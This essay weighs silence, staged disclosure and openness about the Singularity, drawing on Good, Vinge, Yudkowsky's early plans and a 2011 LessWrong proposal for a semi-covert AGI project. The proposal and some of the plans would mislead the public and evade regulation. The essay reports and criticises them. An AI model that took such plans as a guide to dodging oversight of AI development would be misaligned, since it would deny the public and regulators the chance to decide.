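# Would public knowledge of the Singularity provoke a backlash? The arguments for silence and for disclosure

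## The idea of the Singularity and how it reached the public

The Singularity is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. People who use the word this way expect predictions based on past experience to fail after that point, because the minds inventing new technology will be better than those trying to predict what they do. In most accounts, a superintelligence, which is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, arrives with the Singularity or soon after.

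Since the late 1990s, some of the people who expect the Singularity have worried about how the public would react to the idea. They feared sermons against it, laws to stop the research and, at worst, attacks on the researchers, and some of them concluded that it was safer to tell the general public little or nothing. Others who expected the Singularity thought that silence would fail because the idea would get out anyway, and that it was wrong because the public had a right to know. The idea itself is older than this dispute.

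### Good's argument and Vinge's forecast

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early writing on the subject). I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, described the mechanism that later writers took up. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a little more. The builders would then teach the machine how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively after that, far faster than ever before, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

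Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that people still quote. It starts from an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and runs like this:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than any person at designing machines.
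3. The machines it designs are better designers in their turn, so the process repeats and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called this process the "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Despite that condition, the paper argues for building such a machine rather than warning against it. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

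The argument depends mostly on step 3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has argued at different times for keeping the idea quiet and for publicizing it, half-seriously worked through the arithmetic in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001). He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years, and that computers then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now run twice as fast, and the next two take six months and three months. Those intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), and an unlimited number of doublings fits within that time, so on paper computing speed reaches infinity on a particular date.

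The calculation assumes that every doubling is equally hard. If each one takes twice the work of the last, the faster researchers only keep pace, so each doubling still takes two years and there is no intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky later treated this as the key issue for Good's thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

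Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the argument its name. He presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might become "awake"; large networks might wake up together with their users; a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend on computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

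The word "singularity" comes by analogy from the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. Vinge expected forecasting to break down in a similar way, mainly because superhuman minds could differ from ours in kind and not only in speed. A human mind running a million times faster would be "weakly" superhuman, and we could still roughly imagine what it would do. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's, and Vinge doubted that a thousand years of high-speed dog thought would produce one human insight. He allowed that the Singularity might never happen. For instance, single neurons might compute far more than most people supposed, in which case the hardware of 1992 was as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

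Vinge was much gloomier than Good. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the online version of the symposium text, forecasts in its abstract that superhuman intelligence will arrive within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. Vinge considered human extinction as one possible outcome, but it was not the one he found most frightening.

Vinge thought that even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", progress would continue, because the economic and military advantage was so large that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that radical ideas were spreading faster. In the mid-1960s a science-fiction idea took decades to reach the general culture; by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, and he expected the Singularity to become a commonplace idea. If he was right on both counts,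 silence could not last and public alarm could not stop the machines, so the choice between silence and disclosure would matter little. But he cited no case of a failed ban to support his claim about how rivals behave. The eighteen months is one novelist's impression, and Vinge himself wondered whether he was just losing his imagination with age.

### The people who wanted it

The Singularitarians concluded from Vinge's abstract that the Singularity ought to come sooner, though most readers would not. "Singularitarian" had earlier meant someone who advocates the idea that technology will cause a singularity in human history. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) narrowed it to someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about.

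Part of Yudkowsky's motive was humanitarian. About 150,000 people die every day, he wrote, and he was working to end death, poverty, cruelty and other ills permanently. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way. He also feared nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials molecule by molecule, which he believed would lead inevitably to a short war covering the whole planet. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence", he wrote, and an intelligence might at least have a conscience. He therefore saw no safety in delay, because people would die each day it lasted, and a delay imposed by force would only push the work towards rogue states and terrorists.

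The same document contained plenty to alarm an outsider. Yudkowsky accepted that superintelligences might have no use for people and break them up for "spare atoms". He argued that even a Singularity certain to exterminate humanity "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", since dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. The *Principles* did exclude anyone who wanted a private Singularity and was not willing to share everyone else's fate. Still, a reader could understand the Singularitarians correctly and be frightened of them, which matters because supporters of silence often argue that the public would react out of ignorance and reflex. Yudkowsky already thought that "future panic" was the greatest single danger to everyone. He also asked members who held religious views of the event to mention them at most once, to keep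 the movement from "turning into a religious war".

### From mailing lists to the White House

In the 1990s, the idea of the Singularity circulated among people already interested in such ideas. *A double feature on the extropians* describes the Extropians as an online group of techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits). Much of the early discussion took place on their email list. Its notable members included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*.

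In April 1999, in *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky announced a smaller mailing list for people who wanted to act. He vetted every applicant, looked for people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and told members to treat posts as semi-confidential unless marked public. Popularizing the Singularity was still an approved topic, and one of the first things he promised to post was data on how the average Internet user reacted to the idea. The question of public reaction is therefore about as old as the organized movement. Another list, SL4, sent its first email on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how futuristic an idea a person can consider calmly.

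In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word into ordinary bookshops. It cheerfully forecast that people would merge with their machines, and it dated the Singularity to 2045. The Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, began in 2006. The Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) reported about 1,000 attendees at the Summit, with coverage in *Time* and the *New York Times*, and more than 100,000 visitors a month to LessWrong, its discussion site. These are the organization's own figures, and LessWrong was mostly about reasoning and decision theory, so fewer people must have come to read about superintelligence. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000 to avoid "fad television programs about the Singularity",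 but by 2011 his institute was listing radio and documentary appearances among its tasks.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) changed both the tone of the discussion and its audience. It was a philosopher's book from a university press, mostly about how things could go wrong, and it became a bestseller. In November 2015 the *New Yorker* ran a long profile of Bostrom. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so the leaders of companies building the technology were now publicly warning that it might kill everyone. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title and had an organized publicity campaign behind it.

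Most recently, on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now promotes a "Presidential SI Challenge" for schoolchildren. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, while California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the term.

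The order popularizes the term "Super Intelligence" without conveying the idea behind it. It applies the term to everything federal law already calls artificial intelligence, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that recommends films would qualify. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. Americans who have heard of "super intelligence" since that autumn may therefore never have encountered the claim that machines could far surpass human beings, and a pollster who uses the term without explaining it risks measuring opinions about chatbots.

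The message also varied. Kurzweil was hopeful, Bostrom warned of danger, and the 2025 book predicted human extinction that might still be prevented. A hostile reaction to one of these messages would not show how people would react to the others.

### Silence, technical secrecy and the forms of backlash

Silence here means choosing not to tell the general public about the prospect of superintelligence. Technical secrecy means withholding what is needed to build it, such as methods, code, test results, or a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make the model work). People often confuse the two, but either can exist without the other. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed giving away the source code of an AI architecture while directing talk of its ultimate purpose to technophiles. A later note on the plan replaced the open code with a private research team because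 Yudkowsky had come to think that a small team might manage the job alone, not because of concerns about public opinion. The leading American AI companies now do the reverse of the original plan. They keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves, while their executives publish essays about superintelligence.

Arguments for withholding a model's weights do not carry over to withholding the idea of the Singularity. A laboratory can keep weights secret, and a rival would have to spend a great deal of money to reproduce them. Good's argument, however, is only three sentences long, and anyone who has heard it can repeat it.

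Backlash covers any hostile reaction to the idea or to the people who hold it. The mildest form is ridicule, which for years was also the most common. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* introduced Yudkowsky as a smart person who believes "preposterous" things, and gave as another example a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, dismissing the fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex". Ridicule injures nobody, but it can make it harder for a young field to raise money and attract recruits.

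Religious condemnation could mean anything from a television preacher's sermon to formal church teaching. Restrictive laws could range from disclosure rules and limits on public funding to outright prohibition. In 2000, Yudkowsky thought the milder measures were more likely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. Giella reports that in December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Protest means marches, pickets and other public pressure that stops short of force. Violence includes sabotage and threats as well as attacks on people or buildings.

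Whether a public reaction seems harmful depends on what one thinks of superintelligent AI. A Singularitarian in 2000 would have seen a law against AI research as a disaster that might leave the future to be decided by a superweapon. For someone who accepts the argument of the 2025 book, the whole purpose of telling people is to get such a law passed, and a large protest in favour of it is good news. Both could dread violence but disagree about nearly every other reaction on the list.

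## The case for not telling the public

Yudkowsky made the fullest early case for silence in *The Plan to Singularity*. His email announcing it on January 1, 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), gave 2010 as the target date, though he preferred 2005 in the document itself. The plan would therefore have required silence for only five or ten years.

### The reactions Yudkowsky hoped to avoid

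As far as Yudkowsky knew in 2000, no group yet opposed what the Singularitarians were doing, and he wanted to keep it that way. He hoped to win over internet tycoons and programmers, but he worried about the reactions of many more groups. In America alone, these included chief executives, Greenpeace, politicians, television reporters, televangelists, "honest religious fundamentalists", the middle class and unemployed truck drivers. He expected a substantial fraction of the population to react badly, either because the Singularity contradicted their deeply held moral principles or because their automatic reactions came from *Star Trek*.

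Those two causes call for different responses. Someone who dislikes thinking machines because of a television villain might change their mind after hearing more, but someone who believes that making a mind is wrong probably won't. A fuller explanation would only make that conflict clearer, so the case for silence is much stronger when the objection is moral.

Yudkowsky also saw little to gain from general publicity. He guessed that at least 1,000 people had to read an article to produce one helpful Singularitarian, or perhaps 100 if the readers already liked futuristic technology. By that estimate, an article with a million ordinary readers would bring in at most a thousand helpers and introduce the idea to at least 999,000 other people, some of whom would hate it. He didn't expect much money from the public either, because even charities that ask for small donations typically get 80% of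 their funds from a few large donors.

The safest route he could imagine needed rich supporters in Silicon Valley, companies happy to use AI, and supercomputer vendors who would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program. Politicians would leave it alone, and the most technophobic groups would be busy with something else. He wanted to start preparing the general public only when it became necessary, or when the movement had the resources for a public fight. He thought that "maybe" the Singularity should arrive without ever becoming a question of public policy, if that was possible. But he recognized that if a public fight started before the movement had begun preparing people, the movement would have lost the initiative.

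The worry about a backlash affected the engineering as well as the publicity. Yudkowsky originally planned to run the final program on many computers across the internet. He abandoned that idea largely because a distributed program would need a lot of public exposure and would be a tempting target for regulators and protesters. Renting a supercomputer would involve far fewer people.

He also planned for the possibility that silence would fail. He said the project should keep copies of its work in several countries, so that it could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI research, the programmers might have to go underground, with anonymous contributors sending in encrypted code. He also advised working where the police were principled enough to act if opponents broke the law. These fallback plans would have continued the work against the public's declared wishes,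 so a citizen who read them would have had a new and fairly good reason to be hostile.

Yudkowsky thought silence would "probably not" work, because it depended on nobody outside a technology-loving minority hearing about the Singularity, believing in it or passing it on. He called this "a pretty fragile situation" and expected that if the Singularitarians did not spread the idea, someone else would. He therefore saw no point in toning down the movement's advanced web pages. Its enemies, he thought, would accuse it of plotting the end of humanity whether or not it admitted to this. Silence could still give the movement an early period in which to choose its own words and audiences, and much of the *Plan*'s advice on writing is about using that period well.

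So he was only against seeking out people who weren't interested, and was happy for interested people to find everything. He put the *Plan*, including its fallback measures, on a public website. In May 2000 he announced a design for a self-improving AI in another email, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), and asked readers to tell their friends, and to have those friends tell theirs.

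### How fear might spread

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky argued that a warning about one technology can endanger others. He feared nanotechnology but refused to campaign for a ban on it, partly because "technophobia spreads". If somebody persuaded a member of Congress to regulate nanotechnology, anyone who then looked into the subject, even briefly, would find that AI and brain implants raise similar worries. A campaign for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would end in a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" that covered all three. This reasoning underlies his warning about "future panic".

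Yudkowsky also argued from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking the other, but both are worse off if both attack than if neither does. Some futurists thought that nanotechnology would destroy the world and AI would save it, while others thought the reverse. If each camp warned the public about the technology it feared, the warnings would harm both technologies. He thought the camps would gain more by leaving each other alone.

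This is an argument against campaigning for bans, but it also applies to warnings. A frightening book about nanotechnology could start the same chain of inquiry as a bill in Congress, even if its author only wanted people to be careful. If fear does spread this way, anyone who issues a warning risks doing damage they didn't intend.

Yudkowsky offered little evidence that fear of one technology spreads widely to others. The two bills are imaginary. The technologies he said Luddites would have stopped, including cars, penicillin, heart transplants and the printing press, all went ahead despite opposition. He also supported stopping the spread of nuclear weapons once they existed, which suggests he thought a government could restrict one technology without the restriction spreading to others. The United States has licensed nuclear power stations since the 1950s without ever requiring a licence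 to build a computer. Fear may well spread to technologies that seem similar, but "future panic" as he described it would require it to spread much further.

### Whether the public gets a say

Even if the public would object, it may not have a right to. Yudkowsky argued in the *Plan* that decisions about the final AI were engineering questions, and that even a "planetary plebiscite" probably would not help, because a political question has no natural boundary. If the Singularitarians may vote on the AI's goals, there is no clear reason to exclude the institute's board, the government or every television commentator. He preferred to leave the decision to the engineers who would have made it if it were less important.

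Yudkowsky held this view even though he generally distrusted secrecy and concentrated power, including his own. He wanted the future Singularity Institute to publish its accounts and even its salaries, and he thought that secrets usually served only the people who kept them. But the regress he described continues past the engineers. Somebody has to hire them and pay for the supercomputer, and an outsider can ask "why these people?" about a team of programmers as easily as about a board of directors.

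In *Self-improving AGI*, posted on LessWrong in 2011, a pseudonymous German writer with a background in psychology asked whether a "confrontational" or a "secretive" approach was better. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. The writer thought that talking about it was harmless while outsiders took it for science fiction, but would become dangerous once robots and other advances made it believable. People would then realize that the movement was not "some kind of technophile crackpot religion" and would start fighting it instead of ignoring it. The writer expected serious violence, and thought some foreign powers would be unhappy about an American AGI.

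After a poor reception, the writer added a numbered version of the argument:

- 0.0: Either public consent to building AGI has value in itself, or it is only one possible means to the result we want.
- 1.0: If it has value in itself, we must explain AGI to the whole world in detail and win over a majority. If the majority refuses, we must postpone.
- 1.1: We cannot win that majority, because billions of people will not suddenly become "champions of rationality". Anyone who thinks otherwise has the burden of proof.
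- 2.0: If consent is only a means, we would build AGI with or without it, and public opinion becomes something to manage.
- 2.1: If most people would reject AGI even after a full explanation, then explaining it hurts the project, and it is better to keep at least some aspects secret.
- 2.2: It remains to settle who should know how much, and how to arrange this.

The writer had no answer yet to the last point and had hoped readers would help. Most disputed the earlier steps instead, and the essay's score stayed just above zero.

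The writer cited Gallup polls on evolution as evidence that people cannot be won over. Over thirty years, the share of Americans who believed in creationism had fallen only from 45% to 40%, and the share who accepted evolution without divine help had risen about five points to 15%. One commenter reasonably asked what views on evolution had to do with AI. Many people grow up with a belief about creation and share it with their family and church. Hardly anyone in 2011 had grown up with a belief about superintelligence, so the polls are weak evidence of how quickly opinions on it could change, in either direction. Another commenter suggested that communities could send representatives, so that only a few people would need to understand the subject. The writer replied that elections reward persuasive people, who are not usually the clearest thinkers.

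The argument has a worse problem between 1.1 and 2.0. Even if the public will never agree, it doesn't follow that the builders can do without consent. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will refuse an operation doesn't gain permission to operate. By the writer's own 1.0, a refusal means postponement, so anyone who accepts that consent matters but can't get it should conclude that they must wait. The writer rejected the democratic route "for practical concerns", but practical concerns cannot settle whether the builders owe people a say. The essay's only answers to that question are the writer's greater commitment to rationality than to "undiscriminating democracy", and the remark that people get no say in weapons development. That remark is only half true, since elected legislatures vote on military budgets and ratify arms treaties.

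The choice in 0.0 also leaves out the role of legislatures and other institutions. Hardly any country puts a new technology to a national vote, let alone a global one. Parliaments, courts and regulators can decide without everyone becoming an expert, but they need to know that there is a decision to make.

The essay went well beyond silence and proposed a "semi-covert" international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, whose members would pretend to be building roughly human-level AI and would not mention that it could improve itself. When some people claimed that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world, the public was mostly unconcerned because enough experts said that it would not. The writer hoped for a similar response to criticism of AGI, but also wanted the builders to be as sure that their machine was safe as the physicists were about theirs.

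That last condition is hard to meet. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider could produce had been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. There is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence, and the writer believed that most possible AGIs would "tear humanity to shreds" if their builders didn't know what they were doing. The public would have to trust experts who had already agreed to mislead them on the subject. Commenters objected that a secret team would catch fewer of its own errors and would lose all trust if anyone found out. A more recent essay, the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, opposes secret projects, arguing that they make it more likely that people lose control of the AI and that a few people end up with too much power.

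The writer did not want silence to begin at once, because outreach in 2011 still brought in supporters, while the people who rejected the idea didn't care enough to do anything about it. The writer suggested reconsidering in "perhaps a decade or so". One commenter noted that someone sure that secrecy was essential would hesitate to propose it on a public website.

### From hiding the promise to hiding the danger

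Yudkowsky had feared how people would react to hearing that someone meant to build a superintelligence. In *Opening Pandora's box*, the British futurist David Wood (2015) described a later fear, about how they would react to hearing that it might be a catastrophe. The public might turn against the whole field of AGI, governments might panic and shut the research down, and self-appointed defenders of the status quo might take up arms against the researchers. Wood compared this attitude to that of a clergyman's wife in a well-known Victorian anecdote, who heard that humans were descended from apes, hoped that it was not true, and prayed that, if it was, it would not become generally known.

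Wood took the danger seriously, citing real bombings and a Hollywood film, but he rejected silence. He thought AGI could do enormous good or enormous harm, so he wanted more people thinking hard about it. He believed an accident would become more likely if discussion dwindled. He proposed spreading the idea in two phases. Novels and films would first catch people's attention with vivid characters and some exaggeration. Reviews, blog posts and magazine articles would then add nuance.

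Wood also answered people who thought the subject was too remote to discuss. Learned Europeans in the 1480s knew roughly how big the Earth was, and most of the courts Columbus approached rightly rejected his figures. Spain paid for the voyage anyway, and he reached a continent that nobody had included in their calculations. Wood expected that people would likewise look for AGI despite good reasons for thinking it was decades away, and that they might find something else on the way.

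The second phase is the weak point in Wood's plan. Far more people will watch a film about killer machines than will read a balanced article about it afterwards. Yudkowsky had already predicted in the *Plan* that the movement could choose its material and audience only in the early stages, and that every kind of idea about the Singularity would circulate after that. Wood gives good reasons to think that silence has drawbacks, but he does not show that public discussion would stay measured.

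A supporter of silence could reply that little is lost, because experts can do the hard thinking without the public. That assumes the experts have heard of the problem. In the edited notes of a phone call (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, called pointing out the problem of making AI friendly the Singularity Institute's most important contribution "by far". In his experience, AI developers were not necessarily aware of the problem. But this is a reason to tell AI developers, not the public, unless talking to everyone is the only way to reach the developers.

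### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole case in one place. Put together, it has five premises:

1. People who hear about superintelligence will come to believe that it is possible and close enough to matter.
2. Many of those who believe this will oppose it.
3. Their opposition will take effect, by changing what gets built, when, or by whom.
4. The effect will do more harm than good.
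5. Silence can last long enough, meaning until the machine exists or opposition can no longer affect it.

The conclusion is that people who know about the prospect should not tell the general public.

The fear of a backlash is a better argument for silence than it may seem at first, because a few sincere voters and one badly written law would be enough to cause one, even if the public were neither stupid nor violent. Silence also has some merit as a default, since people who stay quiet now can still speak later but can't make the public forget an idea after they share it.

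Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the five premises alone. Silence also has to make a difference, and it has to cost less than the harm it prevents. Let *p* be the chance of damaging opposition if people speak openly, *q* the chance if they keep quiet, *H* the harm the opposition would do, and *C* the cost of silence, such as lost recruits and lost trust. Silence is the better choice only if

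(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

The case for silence depends on the gap between *p*, the chance of damaging opposition with open discussion, and *q*, the chance with silence. Its supporters mostly argue only that *p* is high. Suppose *p* is 30% and *q* is 25%. Silence then reduces the expected harm by one-twentieth of *H*, the harm a backlash would do, and is worth choosing only if silence itself does less harm than that. If *H* is the loss of everyone's future, one-twentieth of it is still a great deal, which is why people who expect the most from superintelligence find silence the most tempting.

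However, these writers' own predictions narrow the gap by raising *q* towards *p*. The 2011 writer expected people to believe in AGI because robots would surround them, which would happen whether or not anyone on LessWrong kept quiet. Yudkowsky expected somebody else to spread the idea if he did not. Supporters' silence can achieve less as superintelligence becomes more convincing without their help.

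Silence is also harder to keep the longer it has to last. Yudkowsky's plan needed only five or ten years. By 2015 Wood was citing surveys by Bostrom in which AI researchers' average estimate for when human-level AI would have an even chance of existing was 2040, so silence would have had to last another twenty-five years just to reach that even chance. If the idea had a 5% chance of reaching the public in any one year, silence would survive ten years with a probability of about 60% (0.95¹⁰) and twenty-five years with a probability of about 28% (0.95²⁵). The 5% is only an illustration, but any steady risk of discovery can make a plan that looks reasonable for a few years hopeless over decades.

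The fourth premise, that opposition would do more harm than good, is the most disputed. In 2000 Yudkowsky based it on the harm delay would cause. The 2011 writer hardly argued for it. *Self-improving AGI* refers to "our ambitions", "our cause" and "our potentially numerous 'enemies'", and takes for granted that the cause deserves to win. The writer knew that a badly built AGI could kill everyone, but assumed that the people keeping the secret would be the ones who built it well. If they were not, *H* would be negative and public opposition would benefit everyone. Some commenters welcomed opposition as a way to slow careless projects. A group about to build the dangerous machine could make the same argument just as sincerely, and outsiders could not tell the two groups apart, especially if both kept quiet.

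Yudkowsky no longer accepts the fourth premise. In a note added to the *Plan* after July 2000, he called much of it obsolete but kept the old strategies as a fallback and did not single out the advice on publicity. His views changed more later, when he decided that rushing to build a superintelligence had been a serious mistake. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay critical of his forecasting record, says he has publicly given misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone on Earth.

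He now campaigns openly to stop anyone from building superintelligence. That makes sense only if public opposition can have an effect, so he still accepts the third premise. If the quiet route had worked by 2010, as he once hoped, the public would have had no chance to object to his plan, which he has since rejected.

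## The case for telling people selectively or in stages

Staged disclosure is the middle course between silence and telling everyone. It means telling different audiences different amounts about the Singularity, in a chosen order. Anyone who tries it has to decide whom to tell first, how much to tell each audience, and what they can leave out without deceiving people.

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky meant to reach programmers, writers, founders and funders first, through places like the technology site Slashdot and the science fiction magazine *Analog*. Once the movement had a reputable institute behind it, articles in *Wired* and a few well-known converts would win over Silicon Valley. The general public would come last, if at all.

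### Shock levels

To judge how much an audience could take, Yudkowsky used his 1999 scale of "future shock levels", the one behind the name of the SL4 mailing list. A person's level is the highest they can consider calmly:

- Level 0: the technology of everyday life. The average person is here.
- Level 1: the frontier of existing technology, such as virtual reality, and living to a hundred. This is the world of *Wired* magazine.
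- Level 2: medical immortality, the exploration of other planets and major genetic engineering. The typical science fiction fan is here.
- Level 3: nanotechnology, AI as intelligent as a human, and the copying of minds into computers.
- Level 4: the Singularity, superintelligence and the end of life as we know it.

The levels measure how calmly people react to ideas, not how much they know or how enthusiastic they are. Yudkowsky later complained that nearly everyone used them to describe what fascinated people. He put New Agers at about minus three because pyramids could still impress them.

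His general rule was to avoid jumps of more than two levels. A *Wired* reader at level 1 can hear about human-level AI, but writers should save vivid descriptions of level 4 for people already at level 2. He thought future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad, so an article should contain enough to interest likely recruits and not much more.

The rule doesn't work for the largest audience, the general public. It would limit a person at level 0 to ideas from level 2 or below, but Yudkowsky admitted that a writer can't say much about the Singularity without level 3 ideas. He concluded that the public might have to jump three levels.

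The scale also treats opposition as a kind of surprise. In *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a former Singularitarian points out that being comfortable with a wild scenario is different from believing in it. It is also different from approving of it. Someone could discuss level 4 calmly and still think that building a superintelligence would be a crime. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* recommends the scale as a "key tool of memetic engineering", meaning the deliberate design of ideas to spread, and suggests that careful wording can move people up it. Such wording may reduce surprise, but it will do little about moral objections.

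### Three layers of writing

Yudkowsky knew that many journalists regard presenting half an idea, in order to make a better impression, as a form of lying. He wrote that in 1990 he would have found this hard to argue with. The web changed his mind, because a printed article could now carry an address where the reader would find the rest. He divided writing about the Singularity into layers:

- First-step documents are newspaper and magazine articles, television interviews, and any web page that outside sites link to. Most of their audience has never heard of the Singularity.
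- Second-step documents are the websites that first-step material points to. Their readers were interested enough, or horrified enough, to look further.
- Third-step documents are all the other pages on the subject, including the *Plan* itself and Yudkowsky's designs for an AI.

A reporter could still open a third-step document and quote its most alarming sentence, and Yudkowsky expected that one eventually would. He hoped only that busy or careless reporters would stop at the first step. First-step material therefore had to be simple and innocuous enough that a reader could repeat the highlights to friends, even in the wrong order, without starting a panic.

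The main ethical rule for these documents was "invariance under the whole story". A writer could change the scale and the details, but the benefits, risks, hopes and fears had to stay the same once the reader learned the rest, and the reader must not then feel that the first document was a lie. The writer also could not say anything they didn't believe, or appeal to an emotion they wouldn't rely on themselves.

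Yudkowsky gave an example of a description that would fail, an article presenting the Singularity as a group of people with enhanced intelligence who help the rest of us by making scientific advances. He expected something more like minds that could rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule, so he would be describing a future he didn't believe in, and a reader who later found his other pages would know it. His solution was to stay vague about what form the help would take. Each reader would then imagine as much as they were able to, and anyone who later learned more would blame their own imagination rather than the author.

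This solution is rather convenient. The writer knows that most readers will form a picture the writer thinks is wrong, and relies on this. Vagueness is fair when the writer doesn't know the answer either, but Yudkowsky had a definite answer and was keeping it for later.

The day after announcing the *Plan*, Yudkowsky (2000) condensed its advice on writing into ten mock commandments in *Memetics*. He told fellow transhumanists to give an audience enough future shock to feel it, but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night". They should first offer knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor, not immortality and wealth, which are desires people have learned to find unacceptable in themselves. A 2,500-word article has no room for endless caveats, so they should put those on the web pages it refers to. The tenth commandment repeats the invariance rule and limits the others, because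 a writer who mainly wants to live forever but talks only about the poor has broken it.

### One claim for three audiences

Suppose a writer believes that a self-improving machine could overtake us, and that it might then either help us enormously or kill everyone. The writer could put it in these ways:

- For a newspaper reader at level 0 or 1: Engineers already use computers to design better computers. Some researchers expect a machine that does this work better than any engineer and then designs a better machine still. Machines could end up more capable than people at almost everything. They might cure diseases that have always beaten us, or they might cause a disaster that nobody survives.
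- For a science fiction fan at level 2: Once an AI can do AI research as well as its programmers, it can redesign itself, and the new version can do the same. Within a few years we might share the planet with minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a dog's. They could stop us from ageing. They could also get rid of us, and we probably couldn't prevent it.
- For a transhumanist at level 3: A self-improving AI could invent molecular machines and take planets apart for raw materials. It could copy human minds into computers, where they might live for millions of years. If its goals left no room for us, it could use our atoms for something else.

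A person who reads all three in order learns some astonishing things but never has to unlearn anything important. In all three, the machine overtakes us by the same process, and the newspaper reader has already heard that everyone might die.

One version fails because it contains a lie. It says that researchers are developing a program that will help scientists to cure diseases, and that people will always have the final say, but the writer doesn't believe the last part. A subtler failure is to print the sentence "A machine that improves its own design could help to cure cancer and end poverty" and say nothing about the danger. The writer believes that sentence, but a reader who supported the research because of it, and then learned that the writer also thought the machine might kill their children, would rightly feel tricked.

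Under the invariance test, a writer can leave out the planets and the molecular machines, but not the possibility that everyone dies. This is a problem for anyone who adopted staged disclosure to avoid a backlash, because that possibility is the part most likely to cause one, and people don't need to be at level 4 to dislike it.

### Teaching or manipulation

An obvious objection is that it is manipulative to decide what other people may know in order to get the reaction you want. Yudkowsky openly wanted readers to respond warmly to the exciting parts of the Singularity before they reached a long discussion of the apparent drawbacks, most of which he considered moot. He argued that someone who comes to care about a goal may reasonably become willing to accept the risks of pursuing it. He conceded that this could also look like leading someone "down the garden path", depending on what the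 right answer is. But he ruled out using a reader's attachment to the goal to persuade them that there were no risks.

The best reply to the objection is that all teaching has an order. Physics teachers cover Newton before Einstein, and nobody accuses them of lying, although Newton's laws are only approximately true. Articles also need an order, because a first paragraph that tried to explain everything would be too hard to follow.

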